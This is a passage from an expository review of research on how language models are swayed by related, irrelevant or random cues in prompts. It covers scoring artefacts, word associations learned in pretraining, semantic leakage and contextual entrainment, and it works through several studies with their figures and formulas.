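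### Matching related and irrelevant cues

The café and milk sentences from the bakery example would make a poor experiment because they differ both in subject and in whether they contain "no". If they had different effects, a researcher couldn't tell which difference was responsible. A fair set of cues varies one thing at a time, as in these invented examples, each of which would go directly before the note.

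| | Without "no" | With "no" |
|---|---|---|
| **Related** | The café next door stays open until five on Sundays. | The café next door has no early closing on Sundays. |
| **Irrelevant** | The oak by the river keeps its leaves until November. | The oak by the river has no leaves in November. |
| **Random** | lantern under grape seven wrote tin slowly of cup east | lantern under grape seven wrote no slowly of cup east |

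Every cue here has ten words, though a real experiment should match the number of tokens. The effect of relatedness is susceptibility under the related sentence minus susceptibility under the irrelevant one in the same column. Comparing the columns gives the effect of the word "no". The random strings show how much the answer changes when the prompt only gets longer, and the irrelevant sentences show what a grammatical sentence adds to that. Each cell needs many different cues, because any single sentence may have its own peculiarities.

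Researchers also need a rule for relatedness that doesn't depend on their own hunches. A knowledge base, which stores facts as links such as "Canberra – capital of – Australia", provides one. A cue counts as related if a short chain of links joins its subject to something in the question, and as irrelevant if no such chain exists. Another method turns the cue and the question into vectors **c** and **q** with an embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning close together, and computes

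similarity = (**c** · **q**) / (|**c**| |**q**|).

Cues from the top of the range are then classed as related and cues from the bottom as irrelevant. Knowledge bases cover named things well but may miss a connection such as the one between "open" and "shut". Embeddings capture that connection but can also give a high score to texts that share only a style or a few words. It is safest to keep only the cues on which both methods agree.

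Word filters are weaker than either. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) used another model to search for instructions that are unrelated to a task but change the results, and they rejected any that contained forbidden words such as "equation" or "calculate". Some of the instructions they found made models favour the first answer option more strongly than a direct order to pick it did. But they had asked for themes of primacy in that search, so these instructions were related to the behaviour even though they were unrelated to the questions.

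The form of a cue can matter as much as its subject. Pagadala and colleagues at first found that two search agents adopted a wrong answer 7 points more often when it came from the user than when it came from the assistant's earlier turn, but the two versions were worded differently. When the user's turn contained exactly the assistant's sentence, the average difference was zero, with an interval from −6 to 6 points. That average combined one model that adopted the user's answer 7 points more often with another that adopted it 7 points less often. A study that compared related remarks by a user with irrelevant text in some other form could similarly mistake an effect of form for an effect of subject.

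### Formatting and large spreads

The best-known evidence for extreme sensitivity concerns formatting, which shouldn't affect the answer. Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar of prompt formats that varies capitals, spaces, separators and the numbering of options. They tested 10 formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the examples in the prompt fixed. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate this sensitivity.

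The best format also varied from model to model. When one format beat another in Llama-2-7B, it also did so in Falcon-7B only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, which share their pretraining, the figure was 61 per cent. This 5-point difference between two pairs of models is only weak evidence that pretraining passes on some preference for particular formats.

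*The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) reports similar instability when the grammar of a prompt changes. OPT-IML 30B, an instruction-tuned model, classified film reviews with 90 per cent accuracy when the prompts were questions such as "Do you find this movie review positive?" and 71 per cent when they were statements such as "You find this movie review positive.", even though its training had included this dataset.

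The scoring in these studies is open to question. Leidinger and colleagues took the most probable target word as the model's answer, even if the model was more likely to write something else. Sclar and colleagues used the same kind of ranking for most results, but also tried exact matching, which requires the model's output to begin with the expected answer. Exact matching raised the median spread to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, partly because some formats led models to give no valid answer. For the Falcon models, the correlation between accuracy and the share of valid answers was at least 0.93, so a format's score depended largely on how often it got the model to answer in an accepted form.

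For one pair of formats, the scoring method reversed which format did better. Under probability ranking, accuracy on a task about stereotypes was 4 per cent when the labels "passage" and "answer" had colons and 83 per cent when they didn't. Under exact matching, the same pair, as printed, scored 61 per cent with colons and 33 per cent without. Adding colons is unlikely to have both worsened and improved the model's grasp of stereotypes.

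### The case that scoring creates the sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) turned this suspicion into a general argument in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with 12 equivalent templates each, and scored the outputs in two ways. First, they used the conventional methods of comparing the probabilities of the answer options or applying fixed matching rules. Second, they gave another language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) the question, the reference answer and the full response, and had it judge whether the response matched the reference.

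On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, accuracy averaged 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of half a point. The wording of the templates could explain the difference. One asks the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that complies gives a high probability to "I" at the point where the scoring program may be comparing "A" with "B", so the score depends on tokens the model was unlikely to produce next. GPT-3's inconsistent ranking of "yes" and "no" when Webson and Pavlick changed the capitalisation may have had a similar cause.

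Hua and colleagues also asked whether different templates put the models in the same order. For *K* models whose ranks under two templates differ by *d*<sub>k</sub>, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ<sub>k</sub> d<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> / (K(K<sup>2</sup> − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation between two templates is 1 if they rank the models in the same order, and with four models it drops to 0.8 if two neighbours swap places. The table gives averages over all pairs of templates for the four open-source models on the first three benchmarks.

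| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The result for MATH is especially good evidence for the artefact view because the benchmark's conventional scoring already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions, leaving the judge little to correct. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023, from 14 points to 2, so the use of newer models doesn't explain the finding. On GPQA, however, the correlation was 0.50, which is too low to indicate anything close to stability. Hua and colleagues' main figure for that benchmark is 0.90, but it includes three commercial models that the conventional scoring left out.

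Their human check also supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Three students marked 600 answers per benchmark, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates, and agreed well with the judge. For 27 per cent of the questions, and 48 per cent on GPQA, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while individual answers change in both directions, and a paired design is meant to detect those changes.

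Hua and colleagues varied only equivalent templates, so they did not test misleading cues. A side experiment by Pagadala and colleagues did, and it produced a large scoring artefact. They gave a small model synthetic questions with and without a wrong hint. The scoring program marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent loss of 38.5 points. Every answer was right, but the prompt had asked the model to add a source marker, and the program treated the marker as part of the answer. The score fell with the hint because the model then added the marker more consistently.

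The arithmetic of such errors is simple. Let *a* be the true accuracy and *r* the share of correct answers that the scoring program recognises. If it never accepts a wrong answer,

measured loss = a<sub>0</sub>r<sub>0</sub> − a<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>,

where 0 stands for the condition without the cue and 1 for the condition with it. If *r* is the same in both, a paired design understates the true loss but can't invent one. In the synthetic test both accuracies were 1, while *r* fell from 0.385 to 0, so the whole loss came from the change in *r*. A cue that alters the form of the answer can therefore look exactly like one that alters its content.

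### Which effects survive better scoring

Several effects of misleading cues remain after these corrections. In the main experiment by Pagadala and colleagues, models lost accuracy when a user insisted on a wrong answer. The loss was 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss when a model judge scored the responses, and 30.8 and 11.0 when they were scored by string matching. The two methods have different weaknesses, so an error in one is unlikely to explain both results. When the assistant's earlier turn stated the wrong answer confidently, the four models together repeated it in 9.1 per cent of responses under both scoring methods.

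Gupta and colleagues compared the most probable option letter with the answer that each model actually wrote. The two agreed on 94 to 100 per cent of prompts for five instruction-tuned models and the smaller training checkpoints they checked. For base models in plain text, agreement was between 60 and 93 per cent in most cases, and 56 per cent for Gemma-2-2b, which often began with a line break. The evidence that OLMo-2's post-trained version gave in more than its base model was weaker with written answers (p = 0.21) than with letter probabilities (p = 0.04). Still, both measures showed the same direction of change from base to post-trained model in every family they tested. This check matters most for base models, because they are the hardest to score and the most important for isolating the effect of pretraining.

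The gains that Batorski and colleagues report from unrelated instructions are harder to interpret. With Qwen3.5-27B, these instructions averaged 73 per cent over seven benchmarks, against 60 for a standard request to reason step by step. But on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, some of the standard prompts scored only 47 to 54 per cent, which is very low for a model of this size. The unrelated instructions had to tell the model to answer the question directly, so they may have raised the score partly by getting it to produce answers that the scoring program could read.

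Answer extraction does not explain every failure, however. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines *GSM-Symbolic*, a test that changes the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems, and finds that with prompts in ordinary language, the overwhelming majority of errors were wrong numbers. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), Gemma 3 rated academic articles on a numerical scale, and the correlation with reference scores varied from 0.176 to 0.279 between equivalent prompts. The answers in both studies were numbers, so the results can't be explained by a scoring method that fails to recognise synonyms or paraphrases.

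Replies in 2026 have also examined the judge itself. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items, each under two instructions with the same meaning. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after they subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself, and the reduction was large enough to matter in practice on two. The effect was greatest when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five. In a much smaller test, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini kept the same majority verdict under two equivalent prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on 7.

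These findings are only a modest objection to Hua and colleagues. Their judge was given a reference answer, and deciding whether "Option B" matches it is much easier than rating coherence. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge also barely changed the ARC-Challenge scores. The objection is stronger for NarrativeQA, which asks for free-form answers about stories. The judge's chance-corrected agreement with the students was 0.67 there, compared with 0.98 on ARC-Challenge. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which concerns product recommendations by AI systems, makes the related point that rewording a prompt can change the form of an answer, its content, or both. The disagreement is not settled, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still describes prompt sensitivity as well documented.

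If the effect of misleading cues is a measurement artefact, there must be a reason why related cues affect scores more than irrelevant ones. Scoring errors that are equally common after every type of cue would shrink this gap but could not create it. Scoring could create the gap only if related cues changed the form of the answers more than irrelevant ones do, perhaps by prompting the model to discuss the cue before it answers. Researchers can check this by reporting, for each type of cue, the share of valid answers or, when they read probabilities, the total probability of the target words. If those figures are equal across cue types and the gap remains, its cause is in the model.

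## The explanation from word associations learned in pretraining

If related cues still affect answers more than irrelevant ones do after better scoring, the simplest explanation is that models learned in pretraining which words go together. On this view, a cue shifts the answer in proportion to its learned association with that answer. The process that leads a model to predict "flowers" after "roses" sometimes leads it to predict a wrong answer after a cue. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, conjecture that stereotypes are common word pairings that a model absorbs while it learns to write fluently. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, suspect that gender bias and many other known biases belong to one large family of learned associations.

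### Association as a number

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For a cue word *c* and an answer *a*,

PMI(c, a) = log<sub>2</sub> [P(c, a) / (P(c) P(a))],

where P(c, a) is the probability that a passage of the training text contains both words. PMI is 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 if they do so twice as often, and 2 if four times as often.

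Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The capital of Australia is", and its training text has a million passages. "Sydney" appears in 5,000 of them, "Canberra" in 1,000, and "opera" and "bread" in 2,000 each. The other counts, also invented, are as follows.

| Cue word | Passages shared with "Sydney" | Passages shared with "Canberra" | PMI with "Sydney" | PMI with "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
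| opera | 200 | 4 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| bread | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

"Opera" occurs in 4 per cent of the Sydney passages and 0.4 per cent of the Canberra passages, a ratio of 10. A model that treated the word as evidence would multiply its odds by this ratio:

P(Sydney | question, cue) / P(Canberra | question, cue) = [P(Sydney | question) / P(Canberra | question)] × [P(cue | Sydney) / P(cue | Canberra)].

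If the model gave Canberra a probability of 0.8 and Sydney 0.1 without the cue, a remark about opera would change the odds of Sydney against Canberra from 1:8 to 10:8, and the model would answer "Sydney". A remark about bread would not change the odds. The logarithm of the tenfold change is the difference between the cue's PMI with Sydney and its PMI with Canberra, so the shift in the log odds is proportional to the difference in association.

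The multiplication is valid only if the cue is equally informative with and without the question. An article that mentions opera is more likely to be about Sydney than Canberra, but an experimenter who mentions opera before a question about capitals gives no information about which city is the capital, so the correct ratio in the experiment is 1. According to the association view, the model applies a ratio that holds for text in general to a prompt where it doesn't hold.

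This version of the view is easy to test. The counts should predict which answer a cue favours, the effect should already exist in base models, and models pretrained on different text should respond to different cues. An irrelevant cue should have no effect, so any effect it does have must have another cause.

### Mispriming and semantic priming in BERT

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave BERT factual statements with a blank to fill in. BERT completed "Birds can" with "fly", but when they put "Talk?" in front, it chose "talk". They call this mispriming. They used only statements that the larger BERT model had completed correctly, so its precision was 100 per cent before they added the misprimes. The table shows how many points of precision it lost on three of the sets of facts. In the many-to-one set, several subjects can share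 an answer, as when many cities are in the same country.

| Misprime | Example before "Munich is located in" | Places of birth | Many-to-one facts | Common-sense facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Dinosaurs? | 11.7 | 22.1 | 52.1 |
| Correct answer to a similar question | Somalia? | 44.7 | 48.3 | 59.6 |
| Wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly | Prussia? | 99.5 | 59.9 | 82.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | Prussia? | 98.4 | 41.2 | 70.6 |

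As the association view predicts, a misprime did more damage when it was the right kind of word for the blank. But Kassner and Schütze chose the Prussia-type misprimes from words to which BERT already gave a fairly high probability, so these needed a smaller boost to become its top prediction. The misprime was also always the wrong answer itself, so BERT might have copied it whenever it fitted the sentence. Kassner and Schütze allow for both association and copying, suggesting that BERT matches the prompt with similar sentences from its training text, with recent context, or with both. The losses after random words are harder to explain by association, since dinosaurs have no particular connection with the location of Munich.

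Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020), in *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, used a better control. They put either a related or an unrelated word before the same sentence, so both prompts had an extra word. The word pairs came from experiments on semantic priming, in which people respond faster to a word such as "pilot" after a related word such as "airplane". For a target word *T*, a related word *R*, an unrelated word *U* and a sentence *C*, they calculated

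facilitation = log<sub>2</sub> P(T | R, C) − log<sub>2</sub> P(T | U, C).

A facilitation of 1 means the target is twice as probable after the related word as after the unrelated one. The researchers also measured how constrained each sentence was, using the probability of its most likely completion, averaged over two sizes of BERT. "I want to become a" is fairly open, while "She opened the door using a" leaves few options besides "key".

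Related words helped most in open sentences, and the benefit shrank as the sentences became more constrained. In the most constrained sentences, they often made the target word less probable than an unrelated word did. In a sentence about someone cooking eggs, a missing item and toast, the larger BERT gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after the unrelated word "meteorite". After "pork", "bacon" dropped out of the top five, so its probability was at most about 0.03. In a sentence about a young artist, "painting" had a probability of 0.79 after "champagne" but only 0.10 after "drawing", because "drawing" itself rose to 0.88. Misra and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which also required the related word to make the target more probable than it was with no added word. At the three highest of their ten levels of constraint, a single related word passed this test in fewer than half of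 the cases for the smaller BERT.

This reversal matters because a question with one correct answer is a constrained context. If the model already gives that answer a probability of 0.8, a related word can lower the probability much more than it can raise it. A researcher who averages over easy and hard items, or over open and constrained ones, might find no effect from related cues because the gains and losses cancel out.

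The reversal also shows that the association between the cue and the correct answer isn't enough to predict the cue's effect. "Drawing" is closely associated with "painting", but it also competes for the same blank. The bacon example is harder for the association view to explain, because co-occurrence counts alone would not have predicted it. BERT's top choices after "pork" were eggs, potatoes, tea, pancakes and cheese, though pork is surely more closely associated with bacon than with tea.

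### Semantic leakage

Semantic leakage is a better test of association than mispriming, because the answer usually isn't in the prompt for the model to copy, whereas in mispriming the wrong answer is. When Gonen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the text "He likes koalas. His favourite food is", it continued with "eucalyptus leaves". A prompt about a woman who got cold feet before speaking and hurt a part of her body the next day led to "ankle", although the idiom has nothing to do with feet. The effect also occurred across languages, with GPT-4o still writing "eucalyptus leaves" when the sentence about koalas was in Hebrew or Chinese and the rest was in English.

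The Leak-Rate measures leakage by comparing each answer with the answer to a control prompt that leaves out the koalas. An embedding model calculates how similar in meaning each answer is to "koalas". A pair scores 1 if the answer to the koala prompt is closer, 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 if they are equal. The rate is the average score as a percentage, so a model with no leakage should get 50. If half of the answers leak and the other half split evenly by chance, the rate is 75, so it should not be read as the percentage of answers that leak.

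The study tested 13 GPT and Llama models on 109 prompts, with repeated samples at several levels of randomness. All the models leaked. The Llama models included both base versions and versions tuned for chat or instructions. Their Leak-Rates on one of the three similarity measures were as follows.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 75.4 |
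| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 76.3 |

Every difference except the one for Llama 2 13B was statistically significant. The base models already leaked, and post-training seems to have strengthened the effect. Gonen and colleagues guess that tuning rewards specific, informative answers, and that "eucalyptus leaves" sounds more informative than "pizza", but they haven't tested this. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study also compared answers from GPT-4o and the tuned Llama 3 70B. Their judgements gave rates of 71.8 and 66.7, so the effect doesn't come only from the embedding models.

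However, leakage may be a reasonable way to write. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) acknowledges that one could argue it keeps a text coherent. A writer who mentions that a man likes koalas just before naming his favourite food often has a reason for doing so. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested one form of this objection by splitting the two facts between different people, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favourite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when the prompt was about one person. Leakage therefore can't come only from inferences about the person described. The experiment doesn't rule out that the models were continuing a text with a koala theme.

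Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with gender. Four base models were more likely to continue with "she" after a sentence about a person shopping at a cosmetics store, or only walking past it, than after a neutral sentence. Across 124 stereotyped places, jobs and activities, the shift after merely coming across one averaged 81 per cent of the shift after taking part, and it went in the stereotyped direction for 119 of them. The researchers had checked these directions against GloVe, a set of word vectors calculated from co-occurrence counts, so for most of the concepts such counts correctly predicted the direction of the shift. This is good evidence for association, though predicting the direction is a weaker result than predicting the size.

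Leakage still happens in recent models, but only when the content of the text is left open. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave five frontier models a secret word to keep out of their writing. The word itself never appeared, but the settings and images of their stories gave it away up to 79 per cent of the time. Short jokes gave nothing away, because the models wrote one of a few stock jokes whatever the word was. This fits the BERT results, in which a single related word had less influence when the rest of the context already determined the continuation. The koala prompts are about a favourite food, which has no correct answer, so leakage there doesn't show that an association can make a model answer wrongly when it has learned the right answer.

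### Errors as competition between keywords

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, studied questions that do have a correct answer. In one, the model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called All-Stars. Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart, but the model chose Clapton. Both musicians were associated with Warner Bros., so the record company is not evidence for either, but mentioning it can still favour Clapton if the model associates it more closely with him.

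They call an association that leads to one of the answers a key. With *k*<sub>r</sub> as the key to the right answer, *k*<sub>w</sub> as the key to the wrong one and *x* as the question, their formula is

P(right | x) / P(wrong | x) ∝ [P(k<sub>r</sub>) / P(k<sub>w</sub>)] × [P(x | k<sub>r</sub>) / P(x | k<sub>w</sub>)].

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first ratio compares how common the two associations were in pretraining, and the second compares how closely the question's wording is tied to each. The formula assumes that the surrounding context doesn't favour either key and that the model's ratios match those in its training text. The second assumption is the main claim of the association view, so it still needs evidence, which the formula can only help organise.

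The evidence comes partly from questions about pairs of scientists, where the model got 612 right and 454 wrong. Tong and colleagues neutralised one keyword at a time by replacing its vector with an average one. The gap between the two answers, in log-likelihood per token, changed by 0.50 on average when the model had been right and by 0.45 when it had been wrong. Strong associations were thus just as common for right answers as for wrong ones. Errors were more likely when keywords had opposing effects, which happened in 19.3 per cent of keyword pairs for wrong answers and 13.7 per cent for right ones. That difference is modest, and about 71 per cent of the pairs for wrong answers showed no clear interaction of the kinds the researchers looked for.

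The team also trained a detector to identify wrong answers from what happened after they removed an influential keyword. For one Llama model, the detector had a 0.95 probability of ranking a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one on trivia questions, but only 0.75 on school arithmetic. An arithmetic error can build up over many steps rather than come from a single keyword, so this explanation probably fits factual questions better than calculations.

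Tong and colleagues tested the influence of frequency directly by inventing 50 pairs of people and training three existing models on facts about them. They varied how much more often one fact appeared with one person than with the other. As the imbalance grew from zero to its maximum, the resulting preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in Ministral-3, from 0.028 to 0.232 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.002 to 0.064 in Llama-3.2. Models may therefore respond differently to a cue even when they have seen the relevant words together equally often. The training changed only the last four blocks of layers after pretraining had finished, so associations learned during pretraining could behave differently.

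### Comparing models with their own training data

Yahia and colleagues tested the PMI formula directly on OLMo 2 and Pythia, whose training data is public. They took pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent", and calculated

ΔPMI = PMI(Italy, lazy) − PMI(Italy, diligent)

from samples of each model's corpus. They then correlated this difference with the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. The untrained models showed no positive correlation. It was significant on both sets of sentences from step 2,000 of pretraining onwards, and in OLMo 2 it lasted through post-training. The preference for stereotypes itself rose most sharply in roughly the first 7 per cent of OLMo 2's pretraining. So the link between counts and preferences appears long before anyone trains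 the model to be an assistant.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, found an association between years and verb tenses. After "In 1960 there", a model usually continues with "was", and after a year far in the future, with "will". The first year for which present and future verbs become more probable than past ones shows what year the model treats as the present. The researchers compared that year in OLMo 2 with the year implied by counts from its training data.

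| | After the main stage of pretraining | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of years and tenses in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The models moved in the same direction as the data. The count of the exact phrase was also a better predictor than the looser count in the main stage, so a model may learn which words follow each other in a particular construction as well as which words share a sentence.

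The association was hard to override. van Adrichem and colleagues put the sentence "The current year is", followed by a target year, in the system prompt. One version of OLMo 2, tuned on prompts of this kind, gave the stated year when asked for it in 94.6 per cent of 351 tests, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 1.7 per cent. The best of nine newer models matched tenses to the year in 53.3 per cent. A learned association can evidently persist even when the model can repeat a statement that contradicts it. Here a relevant statement had too little effect, whereas the usual problem is that irrelevant or misleading cues have too much.

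Such studies show that an association was present before post-training and that counts can predict its direction, but not that the counts are the whole cause. Koalas and eucalyptus occur together in text because koalas eat eucalyptus, so a model that had learned only word pairs and one that had learned facts about koalas would both match the counts. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) illustrates this difficulty using models trained on child-directed speech. Co-occurrence explained the models' early progress in connecting words with things in the surroundings, but the later progress of the more capable designs diverged from it. An older design, the LSTM, matched the counts more and more closely while hardly improving at the task.

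The correlation in the stereotype study also compares ranks, so it shows that pairs with a larger ΔPMI tend to have a larger preference, but not that the preference grows in proportion to ΔPMI. Counts also don't capture differences between training runs. Among ten Pythia models trained on the same data with different random seeds, Yahia and colleagues found that overall stereotyping scores on one benchmark differed by at most 4 points, but scores for physical-appearance stereotypes differed by 19. Small categories give noisier scores, which may account for part of this gap. To isolate the effect of the training text, researchers have to change it and train the model again.

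### One surprising text can be enough

PMI counts every occurrence of a word pair equally, but a model may learn more from some occurrences than others. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, studied this with Outlandish, a dataset of 1,320 short texts that each contain one of 12 keywords. One text is a fanciful passage in which vermilion is the colour of joy. They trained a model on one text at a time, then tested whether it used the keyword where it didn't belong. After training on the vermilion text, the model also gave "vermilion" as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

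They measured the spread with a priming score, the average over a set of unrelated prompts of

P<sub>after</sub>(keyword | prompt) / P<sub>before</sub>(keyword | prompt),

where "before" and "after" refer to training on the text. The best predictor was the keyword's probability in its own text before training. If it was below about one in a thousand, the keyword spread to other prompts, and if it was higher, there was little spread. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and in PaLM 2 it appeared after only three widely spaced presentations of a text. A rare word has a low starting probability everywhere, which could inflate the ratio. But the pattern also appeared among the 110 texts that shared a keyword, where the starting probabilities in the test prompts were the same.

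Sun and colleagues then rewrote the 48 texts with the most spread, adding intermediate steps that made the keyword less surprising. This reduced the median priming score by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by half in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Surprise therefore seems to be a cause of the spread, though the researchers say they still do not understand the mechanism. A surprising word may force a larger change in the model, but priming grew along with memorisation only in PaLM 2, not in Gemma or Llama.

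Two models could therefore have the same co-occurrence counts but different associations, if one was trained on a pairing while it was still surprising and the other after similar text had made it less so. However, this finding is about learning and doesn't directly apply to cues in prompts. When Sun and colleagues put the texts in the prompt instead of training on them, the relation between surprise and priming was much weaker. A sentence evidently influences a model differently in a prompt than in the training data.

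### Does familiar wording work best?

A rival hypothesis also starts from training text but concerns the wording of the whole prompt. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, proposed that a prompt works better when its language is more familiar to the model. They first looked for 108 prompts for a news classification task in the training data of OPT, an open model from Meta, but found only nine. They therefore used perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable. For a prompt of *n* tokens,

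perplexity = exp[−(1/n) Σ<sub>t</sub> log P(w<sub>t</sub> | w<sub>1</sub>, …, w<sub>t−1</sub>)].

On the news task, the largest OPT model scored 41 per cent when asked "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71 per cent when asked for the most accurate label for the article. Across all the prompts for that task, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.77, so prompts with more familiar wording tended to score higher. When the task was to translate single words, the correlation between perplexity and the score for the correct translation was between −0.44 and −0.48 in nine languages. But the correlation was weak or absent on several tasks, and on film reviews prompts with higher perplexity tended to score better.

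Leidinger and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 550 prompts that differed in grammar or in a single word. They calculated the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy for each of five models on each of six datasets. Of the 30 correlations, six were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, but nine were significantly positive. Rarer synonyms often did well. The larger instruction-tuned OPT model classified one set of film reviews with 92.9 per cent accuracy when the prompts used the word "appraisal" and 88.8 per cent when they used "review", although most of the prompts from its training used "review". The word frequencies came from a general web corpus rather than the models' own training data, but this doesn't affect the correlations between perplexity and accuracy, because perplexity is calculated from the model itself.

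The two studies disagree even on the same model and dataset. For the 30-billion-parameter OPT on the film reviews, Gonen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.22 between perplexity and accuracy, while Leidinger and colleagues found −0.37. One possible reason is that Gonen and colleagues generated most of their prompts by automatic paraphrase and by translation into other languages and back, which can produce clumsy sentences, whereas Leidinger and colleagues used short sentences written by hand. Perplexity may separate clumsy wording from natural wording without predicting well which of two natural sentences will work better. Both studies also used the kind of probability scoring that Hua and colleagues later criticised.

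Even if familiar wording did help, it wouldn't explain why a cue favours one answer over another. Only the association view predicts which wrong answer the model will give. In the bakery example, "The cafe next door stays open until five on Sundays" is ordinary English, yet it suggests the wrong answer. A string of random words is unfamiliar, but its perplexity doesn't make "no" more likely than "yes". *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares word frequencies in the corpus and the benchmark instead of measuring the prompt's perplexity, but it also tries to explain overall performance rather than which wrong answer a model gives.

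## The explanation from copying words in the prompt, whatever they mean

A string of random words has no association with either answer to the bakery question, but it may happen to contain the word "no". According to the copying explanation, this alone makes "no" more probable, because a model raises the probability of any token already in its prompt, whatever the token means. Pretraining would teach this because words in real documents tend to recur, so a model predicts text better if it gives earlier words a higher probability. The model would then have a general copying mechanism as well as particular associations, such as the one between koalas and eucalyptus. That could explain why even "Dinosaurs?" made BERT worse at completing a statement about Munich.

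### Contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues call this rise in probability contextual entrainment. They tested it on 15 relations from LRE, a public dataset of facts such as "Canada – capital – Ottawa". Their five models were GPT-2 XL, two sizes of Llama 2, and Llama-3.1-8B with and without instruction tuning. They ran each question with and without a short context in front of it, and compared the two conditions with paired t-tests.

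They mostly report logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(ℓ<sub>t</sub>) / Σ<sub>u</sub> exp(ℓ<sub>u</sub>).

Adding 4 to one token's logit multiplies its odds relative to every other token by exp(4), or about 55. The table gives averages for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The examples accompany a question about what colour mangoes are on the inside. The dataset's answer is "orange". The distracting token is in bold.

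| Context | Example | Distracting token, change in logit | Its probability | Correct answer, change in logit | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are **white**. | +4.1 | 0.5% → 3% | +0.8 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is **Ottawa**. | +4.9 | 0.008% → 0.25% | −1.2 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | **Promotion** | +4.0 | 0.03% → 0.35% | −1.2 | 38% → 34% |

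The distracting token's probability rose in every condition and every model, with p below 0.0001. Some relations supplied as many as 100,000 prompts, so even a trivial shift could be statistically significant, and the size of the increase is more informative. Niu and colleagues describe increases of 10 to 100 times, from starting probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. In their table, the increase is about 30-fold after irrelevant sentences and 10-fold after random tokens. Even so, the distracting token's probability stays below 0.5%, so it rarely competes seriously with the correct answer.

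Related sentences are more likely than unrelated ones to cause a wrong answer, even though both add a similar amount to the logit. A mechanism that ignores meaning can produce this difference because related words are already more probable. "White" was a possible colour for a mango before the sentence was added, while "Ottawa" was not, so a similar boost takes "white" much closer to the top. When the question was which continent Greece is on, the sentence "Japan is in Asia" was enough to make "Asia" the most probable answer.

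In a yes-or-no test, the cued word is already a plausible answer before the cue is added. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.1, adding 4 to the logit of "no" would change the odds from 8 to 1 for "yes" to nearly 7 to 1 for "no". An increase of 4 is probably too high an estimate, because the boost may be smaller for words that are already strong candidates. In the two relations about fruit colours, the distracting colour started within about 3 logits of the correct one, and related contexts raised it by only 0.6 and 1.2. In the yes-or-no example, a boost of 1.2 would leave "yes" ahead.

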